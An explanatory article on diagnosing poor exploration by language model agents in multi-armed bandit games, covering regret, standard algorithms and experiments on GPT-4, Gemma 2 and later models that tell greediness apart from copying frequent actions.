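# Diagnosing why language models make poor sequential decisions before trying to fix them

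## What a diagnosis of bad choices has to explain

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, often dozens or hundreds of times. The software around the model, called the harness, manages its memory, gives it tools and determines when a run ends. These agents write code, search the web, manage simulated warehouses and play games.

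Unlike answering a single question, such tasks involve choices that affect what the agent will know when it makes the next one. An agent that never opens a certain file never learns what is in it. This kind of mistake can leave no visible trace, because the run looks orderly and the better option never appears in it. When the final result is poor, the agent may have stopped trying alternatives too early, or it may have worked out the right move and then made a different one. Diagnosis means telling such faults apart, because they need different fixes. Much of this work begins with a very simple game, where faults are easier to identify.

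### The bandit problem

In a multi-armed bandit, a player picks one option, called an arm, from a fixed set in each round. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average that the player does not know. After each round, the player sees only the chosen arm's reward. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives more practical examples, such as a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks, or a doctor who picks a treatment for one patient after another. Medical trials were the original application.

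Every choice in this game earns a reward and gives the player information. Exploration means choosing little-known arms to learn about them, and exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the bandit as the simplest setting in which the two compete. Checking a doubtful arm usually means giving up a round on the arm with the best record, but a player who never checks cannot find out that the record is misleading.

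Researchers score the play by regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If the best arm pays μ* on average and the arm chosen in round t pays μ(aₜ) on average, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

The formula uses the arms' true average rewards, not the rewards that happened to come up, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce regret. Some regret is unavoidable, since nobody can find the best arm without trying others, so what matters is how fast it grows. A player stuck on a bad arm loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that simple rules can keep regret growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must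 grow at least that fast.

### Four rules for choosing

Researchers often compare language models with four standard rules, which differ mainly in how they treat an arm with few tries. The difference is clear even in a short record where, after 12 rounds, arm A has an average reward of 0.6 over 10 tries and arm B has an average of 0.5 over 2 tries.

Greedy tries each arm once and from then on takes the arm with the highest average so far. Here it picks A. This rule often fails. Suppose five arms pay either 1 or 0, the best with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. If the best arm pays 0 on its single trial and any other arm pays 1, Greedy never goes back to the best arm, because that arm's average stays at 0 while the average of any arm that has paid once stays above 0. The probability of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), so Greedy permanently abandons the best arm within the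 first five rounds in about 35% of runs. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism and adds that a longer trial period makes the failure rarer but does not eliminate it.

Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise does what Greedy does. With ε at 0.1, it would pick A 95% of the time on the record above. Because the random picks never stop, no arm ever drops out for good. But with the same ε in the five-armed game, 8% of rounds still go to worse arms even after the best arm is obvious, so regret keeps growing linearly. Auer and colleagues shrink ε in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. That restores logarithmic growth, although in their own experiments no single rate worked well on every game.

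Thompson sampling was introduced in 1933, in what *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the very first paper on bandit problems. The rule keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward. In every round it draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few tries has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high. If rewards are all 1 or 0 and every average was equally plausible at the start, Thompson sampling would pick B about 38% of the time.

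UCB, short for upper confidence bound, involves no chance at all. It gives each arm a score and takes the highest:

score = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the rule has tried that arm. The rule tries any untried arm first, since it has no score. Arm A scores 0.6 + √(2 ln 12 / 10), about 1.305, and arm B scores 0.5 + √(2 ln 12 / 2), about 2.076. UCB therefore picks B, while Greedy picks A.

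The bonus measures how far the true average could plausibly lie above the observed one. As Slivkins explains, an arm can have a high score because its average reward is high or because the player has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to choose it. An arm's bonus shrinks as the player chooses it more often. If B's average stayed at 0.5, UCB would choose B six times in a row and then return to A.

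Some studies of language models, including those by Krishnamurthy and colleagues and by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025), use a simpler bonus, √(1/n). On the same record, this version gives A about 0.92 and B about 1.21, so the choice is still B. The two versions sometimes lead to different choices, though, so a comparison "with UCB" depends a little on which one the experimenters ran.

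### Two agents with the same total

Now suppose the best arm pays 0.6 on average and the others 0.4, and a game lasts 100 rounds.

One agent settles on an arm early in each run and stays there. It settles on the best arm in half of its runs, with an expected total of 60, and on a worse arm in the other half, with an expected total of 40. Over many runs it averages 50.

Another agent plays the best arm in half the rounds of every run and worse arms in the rest. Its average total reward is 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.4 = 50, the same as the first agent's, so both have an average regret of 10.

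The two agents fail for different reasons. The locked-in agent needs to explore more, because in its bad runs it never gathers the evidence that would reveal a better arm. The wavering agent has tried the best arm 50 times by the end, so it has ample evidence but needs to use it. Telling the wavering agent to explore more would not help, and telling the locked-in agent to stick with the best-looking arm would change nothing, because it already does that.

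Single-run totals are more informative than the average, since the locked-in agent's runs cluster near 60 and near 40. But luck in the payouts shifts any 100-round total by about 5 points either way, and experimenters seldom have many runs because every round requires a call to the model. With ten runs, the locked-in agent's average has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Counting how often each run chose the best arm clearly separates the two agents. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the locked-in pattern in GPT-4, along with what they call suffix failures, runs in which the model never chooses the best arm again after some round.

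Total regret can even rise while an agent makes progress. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent gives up reward on one attempt to explore an unfamiliar part of its surroundings. What it finds cuts the loss due to missing information from 6 to 3, but its total regret doubles from 6 to 12 because the reward it gave up accounts for the other 9 points.

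The same difficulty exists outside games. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that an agent that passes 75% of a benchmark's tasks may fail the rest at random or in one systematic way. The score is the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to rely on the agent.

### Score, failure mode, cause and intervention

A low score is an outcome. A failure mode is a specific, recurring error in what the agent does. For instance, greediness is favouring the best of the few options tried so far, and frequency bias is choosing whatever action appears most often in the history, regardless of its reward. A cause is the condition that produces the failure mode, and changing it changes the error. An intervention is a change to the model, the prompt or the harness intended to remove the error.

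*ProbeAgent* (2026) gives an example from office-style work in which an agent fails to deliver a report. A calculation along the way may have been too hard, in which case a better model might fix the problem. Or the agent may have finished the work but stopped before saving the file, and then a check in the harness might be enough.

GPT-4 often failed to find the best arm of a bandit when the prompt gave it the raw list of past rounds. Part of the trouble was that it read the list badly, although the failure looks like too little exploration. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, removed exploration from the task. They gave models a finished history of a five-armed bandit, with the same number of tries for every arm, and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and tended to do worse as the histories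 grew longer and the averages closer. Encouraging GPT-4 to explore would not fix this. Harris and Slivkins call it a partial explanation, which seems right, because an agent that reads its record badly may also explore too little. GPT-5 mini, a later and small model, answered every one of these puzzles correctly, so a diagnosis of one model may not apply to its successors.

Researchers use the term "failure mode" in different ways. *ProbeAgent* groups failures by their causes and calls the groups failure modes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failure modes by whether they appear in the reasoning, the control flow or the action, and notes that one wrong step can cause symptoms much later in the run. Its list includes both premature termination, which is a pattern of behaviour, and insufficient context, which is closer to a cause. It therefore helps to check whether a label refers to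 a behaviour or a cause. For example, calling an agent greedy describes its choices but doesn't explain whether the model miscounted, gave too little weight to information or overlooked the untried arms.

A successful repair also does not prove a diagnosis. Further training may raise the score for reasons unrelated to the fault that prompted it. The repair supports the diagnosis only if the specific failure becomes rarer, and even then the training may have changed several things at once.

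### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from statistics on ordinary runs, such as how often the agent picks the best arm or what share of the arms it has tried at least once (its action coverage). These statistics describe behaviour under the conditions that matter, but they are weak evidence about causes because several things change together in an ordinary run. The arm an agent has chosen most often is usually also the arm with the best average so far, so an agent that copies frequent actions and an agent that follows rewards can produce the same record.

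Experimenters can break that tie by changing one feature of the input. Schmied and colleagues built histories that repeated a single action up to 100 times and recorded what the model chose next. If the model favors the repeated action regardless of its reward, then frequency is driving the choice. But an agent might never produce such a history by its own play. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that single choices, even those of UCB and Thompson sampling, varied a great deal with the method used to generate the history, so a result on one set of histories may not hold on another.

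The third sort of evidence comes from comparing the model with a reference policy, a decision rule whose properties are known. UCB and Thompson sampling are useful references because mathematicians have proved limits on their regret. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses them as upper-bound references rather than competitors, partly because they pick an arm directly, while a language model has to put its choice into words that software may fail to parse. A gap between model and reference can therefore reflect parsing failures as well as poor judgement. The proven limits are also less informative for very short games. With 20 arms and 50 rounds, UCB spends the first 20 rounds trying each arm once, and in that setting Schmied and colleagues found that some language models ended with less regret than UCB. They attribute this to the short game rather than to better exploration.

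### Chain-of-thought prompting

Many experiments also vary whether the model reasons in writing. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Schmied and colleagues' bandit prompt tells the model to think step by step and to finish with its action in a fixed format so that software can extract it. Writing out steps could plausibly help in a bandit because the model can record each arm's count and average and compare them before choosing. Newer "reasoning" models write out such steps without being told to.

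The written steps also serve diagnosis as a record of how the agent arrived at a choice. They sometimes contain a correct calculation followed by an action that doesn't match it, which is known as the knowing-doing gap. It is uncertain how reliable this record is. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) cautions that written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. When a correct calculation precedes a wrong choice, the model may have failed to act on its result, or the calculation may have had little to do with the choice.

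## GPT-4 on bandits: good scores, lost best options

In 2024 Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore without being trained to. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2 play bandits, giving them only a prompt with the rules and the history so far. Nearly every set-up failed, yet GPT-4's scores often looked as good as those of the standard algorithms. To detect the failures, the group devised other statistics, which later studies have adopted.

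### The game and the prompts

The main game, called the hard instance, has five arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The best arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. A game lasts 100 rounds, and the prompt includes that number. An easier game has four arms and a gap of 0.5.

The prompts vary in five ways, giving 32 designs. The cover story is either a room with coloured buttons or a website that shows advertisements. Some prompts hint that the game calls for exploration; in the button version, the hint is the line "You are a bandit algorithm". The history is either a raw list of rounds or a summary of each arm's number of tries and average reward. The model answers with either a single arm or a probability for each arm, which software then uses to draw one. It either answers at once or reasons step by step first. The group also varied the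 temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, between 0 and 1. Their basic prompt has buttons, no hint, a raw history, a single-arm answer and no reasoning.

Each run takes 100 calls to the model. GPT-3.5 was cheap enough for 20 runs of each of 48 configurations, about 200,000 calls in all. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much per call, so the group did only 10 runs of each of ten configurations in the main game. UCB, Thompson sampling and Greedy need no model calls, so the group ran each one 1,000 times.

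### Why reward could not tell good play from bad

Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescale reward so that 0 is the expected result of playing only worse arms and 1 the expected result of playing only the best. Over 100 rounds, those scores equal 40 and 60 rewards. UCB's median score is 0.55 and Greedy's is 0.40, or about 51 rewards against 48. Greedy loses the best arm in almost half its runs and UCB hardly ever does, but a difference of three rewards is too small to show up reliably in ten runs.

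The gap is small because exploring also costs reward, and 100 rounds leave little time to earn it back. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split the regret of greedy rules into two parts. One is the price of testing arms before settling, which does not depend on the length of the game. The other comes from settling on a worse arm for good, and when all the worse arms pay the same it equals

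T × gap × probability of settling on a worse arm

With a gap of 0.2 and a 48% chance of losing the best arm, Greedy forgoes an average of about 10 rewards over 100 rounds and 48 over 500. Simulations in *DORA Explorer* with the same gap found a similar average regret for Greedy over 500 rounds, 48.5, compared with 17.6 for UCB. At 100 rounds, the medians above imply regrets of roughly 12 for Greedy and 9 for UCB.

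Accepting some risk of lock-in may be sensible if an agent knows that the game ends after 100 rounds. Zhou and colleagues show that greedy rules can match or beat Thompson sampling in short games if every arm starts with some imaginary successes. With three imaginary successes in three imaginary tries, an arm that fails on its first real try still scores 3/4. A rival that succeeds 40% of the time drops below that after about three tries, and the rule goes back to the first arm. But these rules do well because they make lock-in rare, whereas GPT-4 often locked in about as frequently as plain Greedy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues were also using short games as an affordable stand-in for long ones, where the reward lost to lock-in keeps growing.

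### Three statistics for one short run

The group addressed this by counting choices instead of rewards. In an invented game with three arms and ten rounds, for example, A is the best arm and gives a reward with probability 0.6, while B and C each give one with probability 0.4.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | A | B | C | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |
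| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 6, exactly what a player who always chose A could expect.

SuffFailFreq(t) is the share of runs in which the player never chooses the best arm from round t to the end. The group usually sets t at half the length of the game. Here that is round 5, and the player never chooses A from then on, so this run counts as a suffix failure. If three of ten runs failed this way, SuffFailFreq(5) would be 0.3.

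K × MinFrac(t) measures how evenly a player spreads its choices. It is the share of the first t rounds that went to each run's least-chosen arm, averaged over all runs and multiplied by K, the number of arms. A value of 1 means a perfectly even spread, and 0 means every run left some arm untried. In this run, C received one of the ten choices, so the value is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A player who cycled through the arms would score 0.9. A high value is normal early in a game, when a good player is still testing every arm. If it stays high, the player is not using what it has learned, and the group calls this a uniform-like failure.

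GreedyFrac is the share of rounds in which the player takes an arm with the highest average so far. Counting from round 4, when all three arms have an average, the player retries A once while another arm leads, then picks B six times while B leads. GreedyFrac is therefore 6/7, or about 0.86.

Action coverage is 100% in this run because the player tried every arm in the first three rounds. SuffFailFreq detects the problem, but computing it requires knowing the best arm, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible in real work.

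### What GPT-4 did

These are the results for most of the GPT-4 configurations in the hard game with buttons, next to the three algorithms. The temperature is 0 unless the row gives another value.

| Player | Median reward | Best arm lost for the second half | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
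| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Basic prompt, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Basic prompt + hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Basic prompt + reasoning | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Basic prompt + summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Basic prompt + probabilities as answer | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

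Anyone choosing by reward would pick the basic prompt at temperature 1. Its median of 0.70 corresponds to about 54 rewards, three more than UCB's. But in four of its ten runs, GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of the game. The median doesn't show these failures because in most of the other runs GPT-4 found the best arm quickly and stayed on it, and the median falls among the lucky runs when they make up more than half.

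The last row shows the only configuration that Krishnamurthy and colleagues count as a success. Its median score of 0.47 equals Thompson sampling's and is lower than those of several failing configurations. The configuration had no suffix failures, and its other statistics also resemble Thompson sampling's.

Asking for probabilities also eliminated suffix failures, but GPT-4 then spread its choices too evenly. The group counts 0.41 as a failure and 0.33 as a success, a difference that looks small for ten runs. Games of 200 rounds give better evidence. In those games, UCB and Thompson sampling spread their choices less evenly over time, but GPT-4 with the probability prompt did not, and by the end its reward was clearly lower than theirs.

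The group ran the basic prompt for 500 rounds, 20 times, to test the study's central assumption that suffix failures lower reward in the long run. In more than 60% of the runs, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a handful of times and then never again. This time its average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling, so the assumption held. This is the study's only direct test of the assumption, and it covers a single prompt.

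The other models did worse. GPT-3.5 with the hint, the summary and reasoning lost the best arm in 85% of runs, and Llama 2 lost it in 50% to 100%, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 did far better in the easy game, where none of its 27 runs with buttons had a suffix failure, although Greedy fails in 19% of such games. The group suggests that GPT-4, like Greedy, does well when rewards are not very noisy, so an easy bandit is a poor test of exploration.

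### Changing one part of the prompt

The prompts differ in separate parts, so comparing pairs of them is a small test of what causes the failures. No single addition to the basic prompt solved the problem. GPT-4 still had suffix failures in at least half its runs when the hint, the summary or the request to reason was added alone.

The summary did change how GPT-4 failed. With the raw list, it chose the arm with the best average in only 52% of rounds, compared with 99% with the summary. Suffix failures were about as common in both cases, at 50% and 60% respectively. With the summary, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like Greedy. With the raw list, it also got stuck, but often on an arm that didn't even have the best average. This fits Harris and Slivkins's finding that GPT-4 reads raw histories badly. A suffix failure therefore doesn't prove greediness, since an agent can lose the best arm by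 following the averages too closely or by barely following them.

The cleanest test of the summary takes the successful configuration and replaces the summary with the raw list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran both versions for 200 rounds, 40 times each. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw list. Median reward was again higher for the version that failed more often, at 0.65 with the raw list and 0.54 with the summary.

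The percentages stand for about one run and five runs. If the two prompts were equally prone to failure, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the count alone is weak evidence. The group also plotted how often each run had chosen the best arm as the game went on. With the summary, almost all the runs climbed slowly towards always choosing it, as Thompson sampling's do. With the raw list, most runs looked like UCB's, but a few fell towards never choosing it. The group also cites work by Park and colleagues in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on this same game when the prompt gave the history in another preprocessed form, and failed without it. Together these results make a decent case that preparing the history helps, but they don't show that misreading it was the only fault, because the summary on its own did not help.

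The last two rows of the table, one a failure and the other a success, differ only in a repeated instruction to think step by step, which the researchers added because GPT-4 often ignored the first one. Suffix failures fell from three runs in ten to none, a difference that could well be chance.

When the cover story presented the arms as advertisements, asking for probabilities no longer led GPT-4 to spread its choices evenly. Instead, it stopped choosing the best arm in two of three runs. Three runs are very few, but the same request seems to have led to opposite failures in two versions of one game. The group never tested the successful configuration with advertisements.

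A short summary is also not always available. Two numbers per arm are enough for a plain bandit, but there may be no summary that short when the best choice depends on the situation, as when different visitors like different films. Harris and Slivkins found that even GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression on a task of this kind, where the situations and actions were described in words.

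### Looking for the cause in single decisions

Full games are expensive, and they show how well an agent performs more clearly than why. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper test. They gave GPT-3.5 the history of 30 completed rounds and asked for the next choice, repeating this with 50 histories. They recorded how often the model chose the arm with the best average and how often it chose the least-tried arm. An agent that is too greedy should choose the arm with the best average too often, while one that spreads its choices too evenly should choose the least-tried arm too often.

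The histories came from random play, UCB or Thompson sampling. The group also ran UCB and Thompson sampling on the same test to learn what good answers look like, and found no fixed standard, because the answers depended on how the history had been produced. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46% of cases when the history came from random play, 26% when it came from Thompson sampling, and 9% when it came from UCB itself.

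This is probably because an arm's number of tries means something different in each kind of history. After random play, an arm has few tries by chance and may well be good, so it makes sense to try it. After UCB play, an arm has few tries because it did badly, so there is little reason to go back to it yet. The same rule, applied correctly, therefore appears to explore more on random histories than on UCB histories.

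The range of acceptable answers was so wide that the test could identify only extreme behaviour. GPT-3.5 with a summary alone chose the leading arm in 82% to 94% of cases and seemed too greedy. With the hint and a raw list, it chose the leading arm only about a fifth of the time and seemed to spread its choices too evenly. With the basic prompt, with or without reasoning, its results fell within the range of the two algorithms. Yet in full games at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 lost the best arm in 50% of runs with the basic prompt and in 80% when the prompt also asked for reasoning.

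The group concluded that they could not judge from single decisions whether a model was too greedy or spread its choices too evenly. A locked-in agent may also spend most of its time in histories that neither random play nor a good algorithm would produce, such as 25 tries of one arm and almost none of the rest. A test without those histories can miss the fault entirely.

### Do later models still lock in?

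GPT-5 mini reads raw histories without error, but bandit tests since GPT-4 suggest that many newer models still lock in. Misreading is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

*DORA Explorer* reports the same suffix-failure statistic for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, over 500 rounds. The model lost the best arm in 90% of runs at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and in 85% at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, the failures disappeared and regret fell from 90 to 35, which was still twice UCB's. The extra randomness kept the model from getting stuck, but also made it choose the best arm less consistently once it had the evidence.

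Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two arms that both paid 25% of the time, so no pattern of choices had a higher expected reward. All three models earned about 25 rewards in 100 rounds. But at temperature 0 they put at least 80% of their choices on one arm in 90% to 97% of the 200 runs. After a round without a reward, DeepSeek and Gemini switched arms only 3% of the time. Staying with one of two equal arms loses no expected reward, but the models had no way of knowing that the arms were equal. When one arm paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, the same habit looked like skill, and each model came within about three rewards of the best expected total in its better settings. The models had to answer with a single token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, so they had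 no chance to reason.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B hand arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%. These models had much more help, because the prompt gave each peer's number of tries and success rate, asked the model to reason carefully, and warned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Each model played 30 runs of 50 rounds.

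For all three models, the distribution of how many times a run chose peer A had two peaks, near 0 and near 50. UCB tended to choose A, but its runs did not cluster at either extreme. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often chose one peer almost every time. The two peaks remained when the peers were equally good.

Some of the runs that ended on the wrong peer were unlucky. A gap of 0.1 is hard to detect in 50 rounds. Even after 25 tries of each, the worse peer would have the better record in about one game in five. But bad luck does not explain why runs committed almost entirely to B, because a run that almost never chose A had not collected enough evidence to prefer B.

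Like the prompt behind GPT-4's one success in 2024, this prompt included a summary, a hint and a request to reason. GPT-4 still locked in on one option, in a game with a different cover story, number of options and gap between the best option and the rest. The 2024 success may therefore have depended on details of that game or prompt. Choi and colleagues also ran larger tasks. In one, GPT-5 could consult other models about difficult science questions. It consulted the same small Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions and hardly tried the others, though that model may have been a reasonable choice among weak alternatives.

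A follow-up with Qwen alone came closer to identifying a cause. The peers now succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, and a run counted as locked in if Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, and in 23% when the prompt gave the UCB formula but left the arithmetic to Qwen. When a calculator supplied the finished UCB scores, no runs locked in, and Qwen's regret almost matched that of UCB itself. So Qwen could use a measure of how much an option deserved another try, but did not reliably produce one. However, with the scores in the prompt, Qwen had to do little more than pick the larger number, and nobody has repeated the test on GPT-5.

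A different design measures how players collect evidence separately from how they use it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them unavailable in each round. The score depends only on whether the player then correctly names the biased button.

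A perfect player would be right in 67.8% of these games. To find out why a real player does worse, the group calculates how often a perfect reasoner would be right using the evidence that player collected. The gap between that rate and 67.8% is the sampling loss, which comes from pressing uninformative buttons. The rest of the player's shortfall is the inference loss, which comes from drawing the wrong conclusion. Human players had a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8, so they were right about 61% of the time.

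Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. High effort cut their inference loss by 10.9 points on average, to 2.9, which is below the human figure. It cut their sampling loss by only 3.0 points, to 5.1. Inference loss started higher, at nearly 14 points against about 8 for sampling, but it also fell more in proportion. Every model in the study had a higher sampling loss than the human players. A lack of thinking time does not seem to be the reason, since one of the eight, the open model gpt-oss-20b, used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on final answers.

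This result does not directly explain lock-in, because sticking with a favourite is correct in this task. Pressing buttons earns nothing, and the best strategy is to keep testing whichever available button currently looks most likely to be biased. At low effort, GPT-5 made the opposite mistake to lock-in and pressed buttons with almost no regard to what it had seen. At high effort, by the end of the longest games, the button it chose to test had on average a 61% chance of being the biased one, given the evidence so far, compared with 80% for the button it named as its final answer.

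## Gemma 2 on bandits: greedy choice and copying of frequent actions

An agent can get stuck on a bad arm in two ways. It may keep choosing the arm with the best rewards so far and never try the others, or it may ignore the rewards and repeat whichever arm it has chosen most often. The two habits look similar in ordinary play, so Schmied and colleagues tested for each one separately in Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. They used the versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B).

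### Arms the models never tried

The game resembles the one GPT-4 played, with coloured buttons and a raw list of past rounds, but the arms give rewards of varying size instead of 1 or 0. For each bandit, the software draws every arm's true average reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the main setting, individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each model played 64 bandits of 50 rounds, with either 10 or 20 arms.

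The main statistic is action coverage, the share of arms the agent has tried at least once. With 10 arms, the 2B model reached 40% coverage and the two larger models reached 65%. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, all three reached only about 25%. Even that slightly overstates how much they explored, because the software plays a random arm whenever it finds no valid answer, which happened about once per game. With 20 arms, the largest models reached 45%. Coverage hardly rose after the first ten rounds, even when the 2B and 27B models played 10 arms for 100 rounds.

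Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also stopped trying new arms early. With 20 arms, the best Llama model tried 65% of them and the best Qwen model 35%. Larger models did not always try more. In the 10-arm game, Qwen's 7B version tried about 10 percentage points more of the arms than its 14B version.

The coverage figures also depend on what the arms are called, so each one describes a model in a particular version of the game. When the arms were named with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with 10 arms and 60% with 20. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) also reports that arm names change how much models explore.

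Schmied and colleagues call this failure greediness, although the standard Greedy rule would reach full coverage by round 10. A flat coverage curve is also not enough to conclude that rewards are responsible, because an agent that copied its last choice would produce one too. The group supports its reading with the probabilities the models assigned to each arm, which were very high for arms that had yielded high rewards. But the example they print is one five-round history in which the most frequent arm had also yielded high rewards, so it does not fully separate greedy choice from copying of frequent actions.

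### When stopping early is sensible

Trying a new arm costs a round that could have gone to a good one, so low coverage is not always a mistake in a short game. A simple plan shows how the cost and benefit balance. Suppose one try reveals an arm's true average. The agent tries n arms once each, then plays the best of them for the rest of the 50 rounds. An arm picked blindly pays 0 on average, so the expected total is

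(50 − n) × E(n)

where E(n) is the expected value of the highest of n draws from the normal distribution above.

| Arms tried | E(n) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 47.4 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 55.8 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 58.1 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 60.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 61.6 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 56.0 |

With 20 arms available, the best number to try is about 12. Trying nine, as the largest Gemma models did on average, lowers the total by only one point, while trying all 20 lowers it by about six. Real rewards in the main setting are much noisier than this, but if the agent still commits after one try of each arm, the noise reduces every total in the table by the same 29%, so the ranking does not change.

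This fits the regret results, in which the 9B and 27B models did better than UCB with 20 arms. Schmied and colleagues reasonably attribute that to the short game, but the short game also weakens their claim that greediness is even more apparent with 20 arms. Coverage fell from 65% with 10 arms to 45% with 20, but the number of arms tried rose from about 6.5 to 9.

The evidence that stopping early is a real error is stronger with 10 arms, where the best plan is to try them all. Stopping at four, as the 2B model did, loses 14 points out of 62, while stopping at six or seven loses between 3 and 6. In a game of 100 rounds, stopping at four loses about 40 points. An agent that took the remaining rounds into account would explore more in the longer game, but the models' coverage stayed flat.

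The group also changed the 10-arm game so that the agent had to try every arm once at the start. Of the seven changes they tested, this one helped the most, and it lowered regret at every model size. The models could evidently use information about the other arms when they had it. This is fairly direct evidence that missing information was hurting them, although it doesn't explain why they failed to collect it.

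A model can also have low regret and still explore poorly. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models had lower regret after training on bandits, but more suffix failures.

### Repeating one action up to 100 times

To separate copying from following rewards, the group built histories in which the most frequent arm was not the best one.

1. A random rule plays 2 to 10 rounds of a 10-arm bandit.
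2. The researchers repeat the last action of this history between 0 and 100 times.
3. For each version, they read from the model the probability of each arm as the next choice.
4. They sort the choices into frequent (the most common arm in the history), greedy (the best-paying arm tried so far) and other.

Suppose red gave a reward of 1.5, blue 0.2 and green −0.4, and the researchers repeat green 50 times in the history. Choosing green again counts as "frequent", choosing red counts as "greedy", and choosing pink, which does not appear in the history, counts as "other". If the most frequent arm also has the highest reward, choosing it counts as greedy, so a "frequent" choice always means the model passed over a better arm in the history.

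The 2B model chose the frequent action 96% of the time and became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time and became less certain with more repetitions, but it mostly chose greedily. In the example, the small model would usually press green and the large one red, and neither would be likely to try pink.

This is a much better test of copying than coverage is, because it changes only one part of the input. But the repeated action is also always the most recent one, so a model that copies its last action would look the same as one that copies the most common action. Ending the history with other arms after the repetitions would distinguish the two.

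The researchers also read the probabilities directly, before the model wrote any reasoning. The 40% and 65% coverage figures come from games with written reasoning, so the 2B model may copy less in those games than in the test.

The test also used unrealistic histories, since a 50-round game cannot contain 100 repetitions of a bad arm. This matters because Krishnamurthy and colleagues had already found that single choices depend heavily on how the history came about. But the 2B model chose the frequent action 70% of the time even with at most ten repetitions, which could easily occur in a real game. The published results of the test cover only the 2B and 27B models. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the group repeated the coverage analysis but not this test.

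### Why one remedy would not suit both

The 27B model already responds to rewards, so a prompt telling it to choose the arm with the best rewards so far would change little or make its choices worse. The same prompt addresses the 2B model's fault, which is copying frequent actions. An instruction to try new arms would give the 27B model the information it lacks, but the 2B model might try a better arm and then return to the one that appears most often in its history.

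Changing the format of the history could also affect greedy and copying models differently. A summary of each arm's average reward removes the long run of identical lines that a copying model may be responding to. It helps a greedy model less, and GPT-4 played almost exactly like the Greedy rule when given such a summary.

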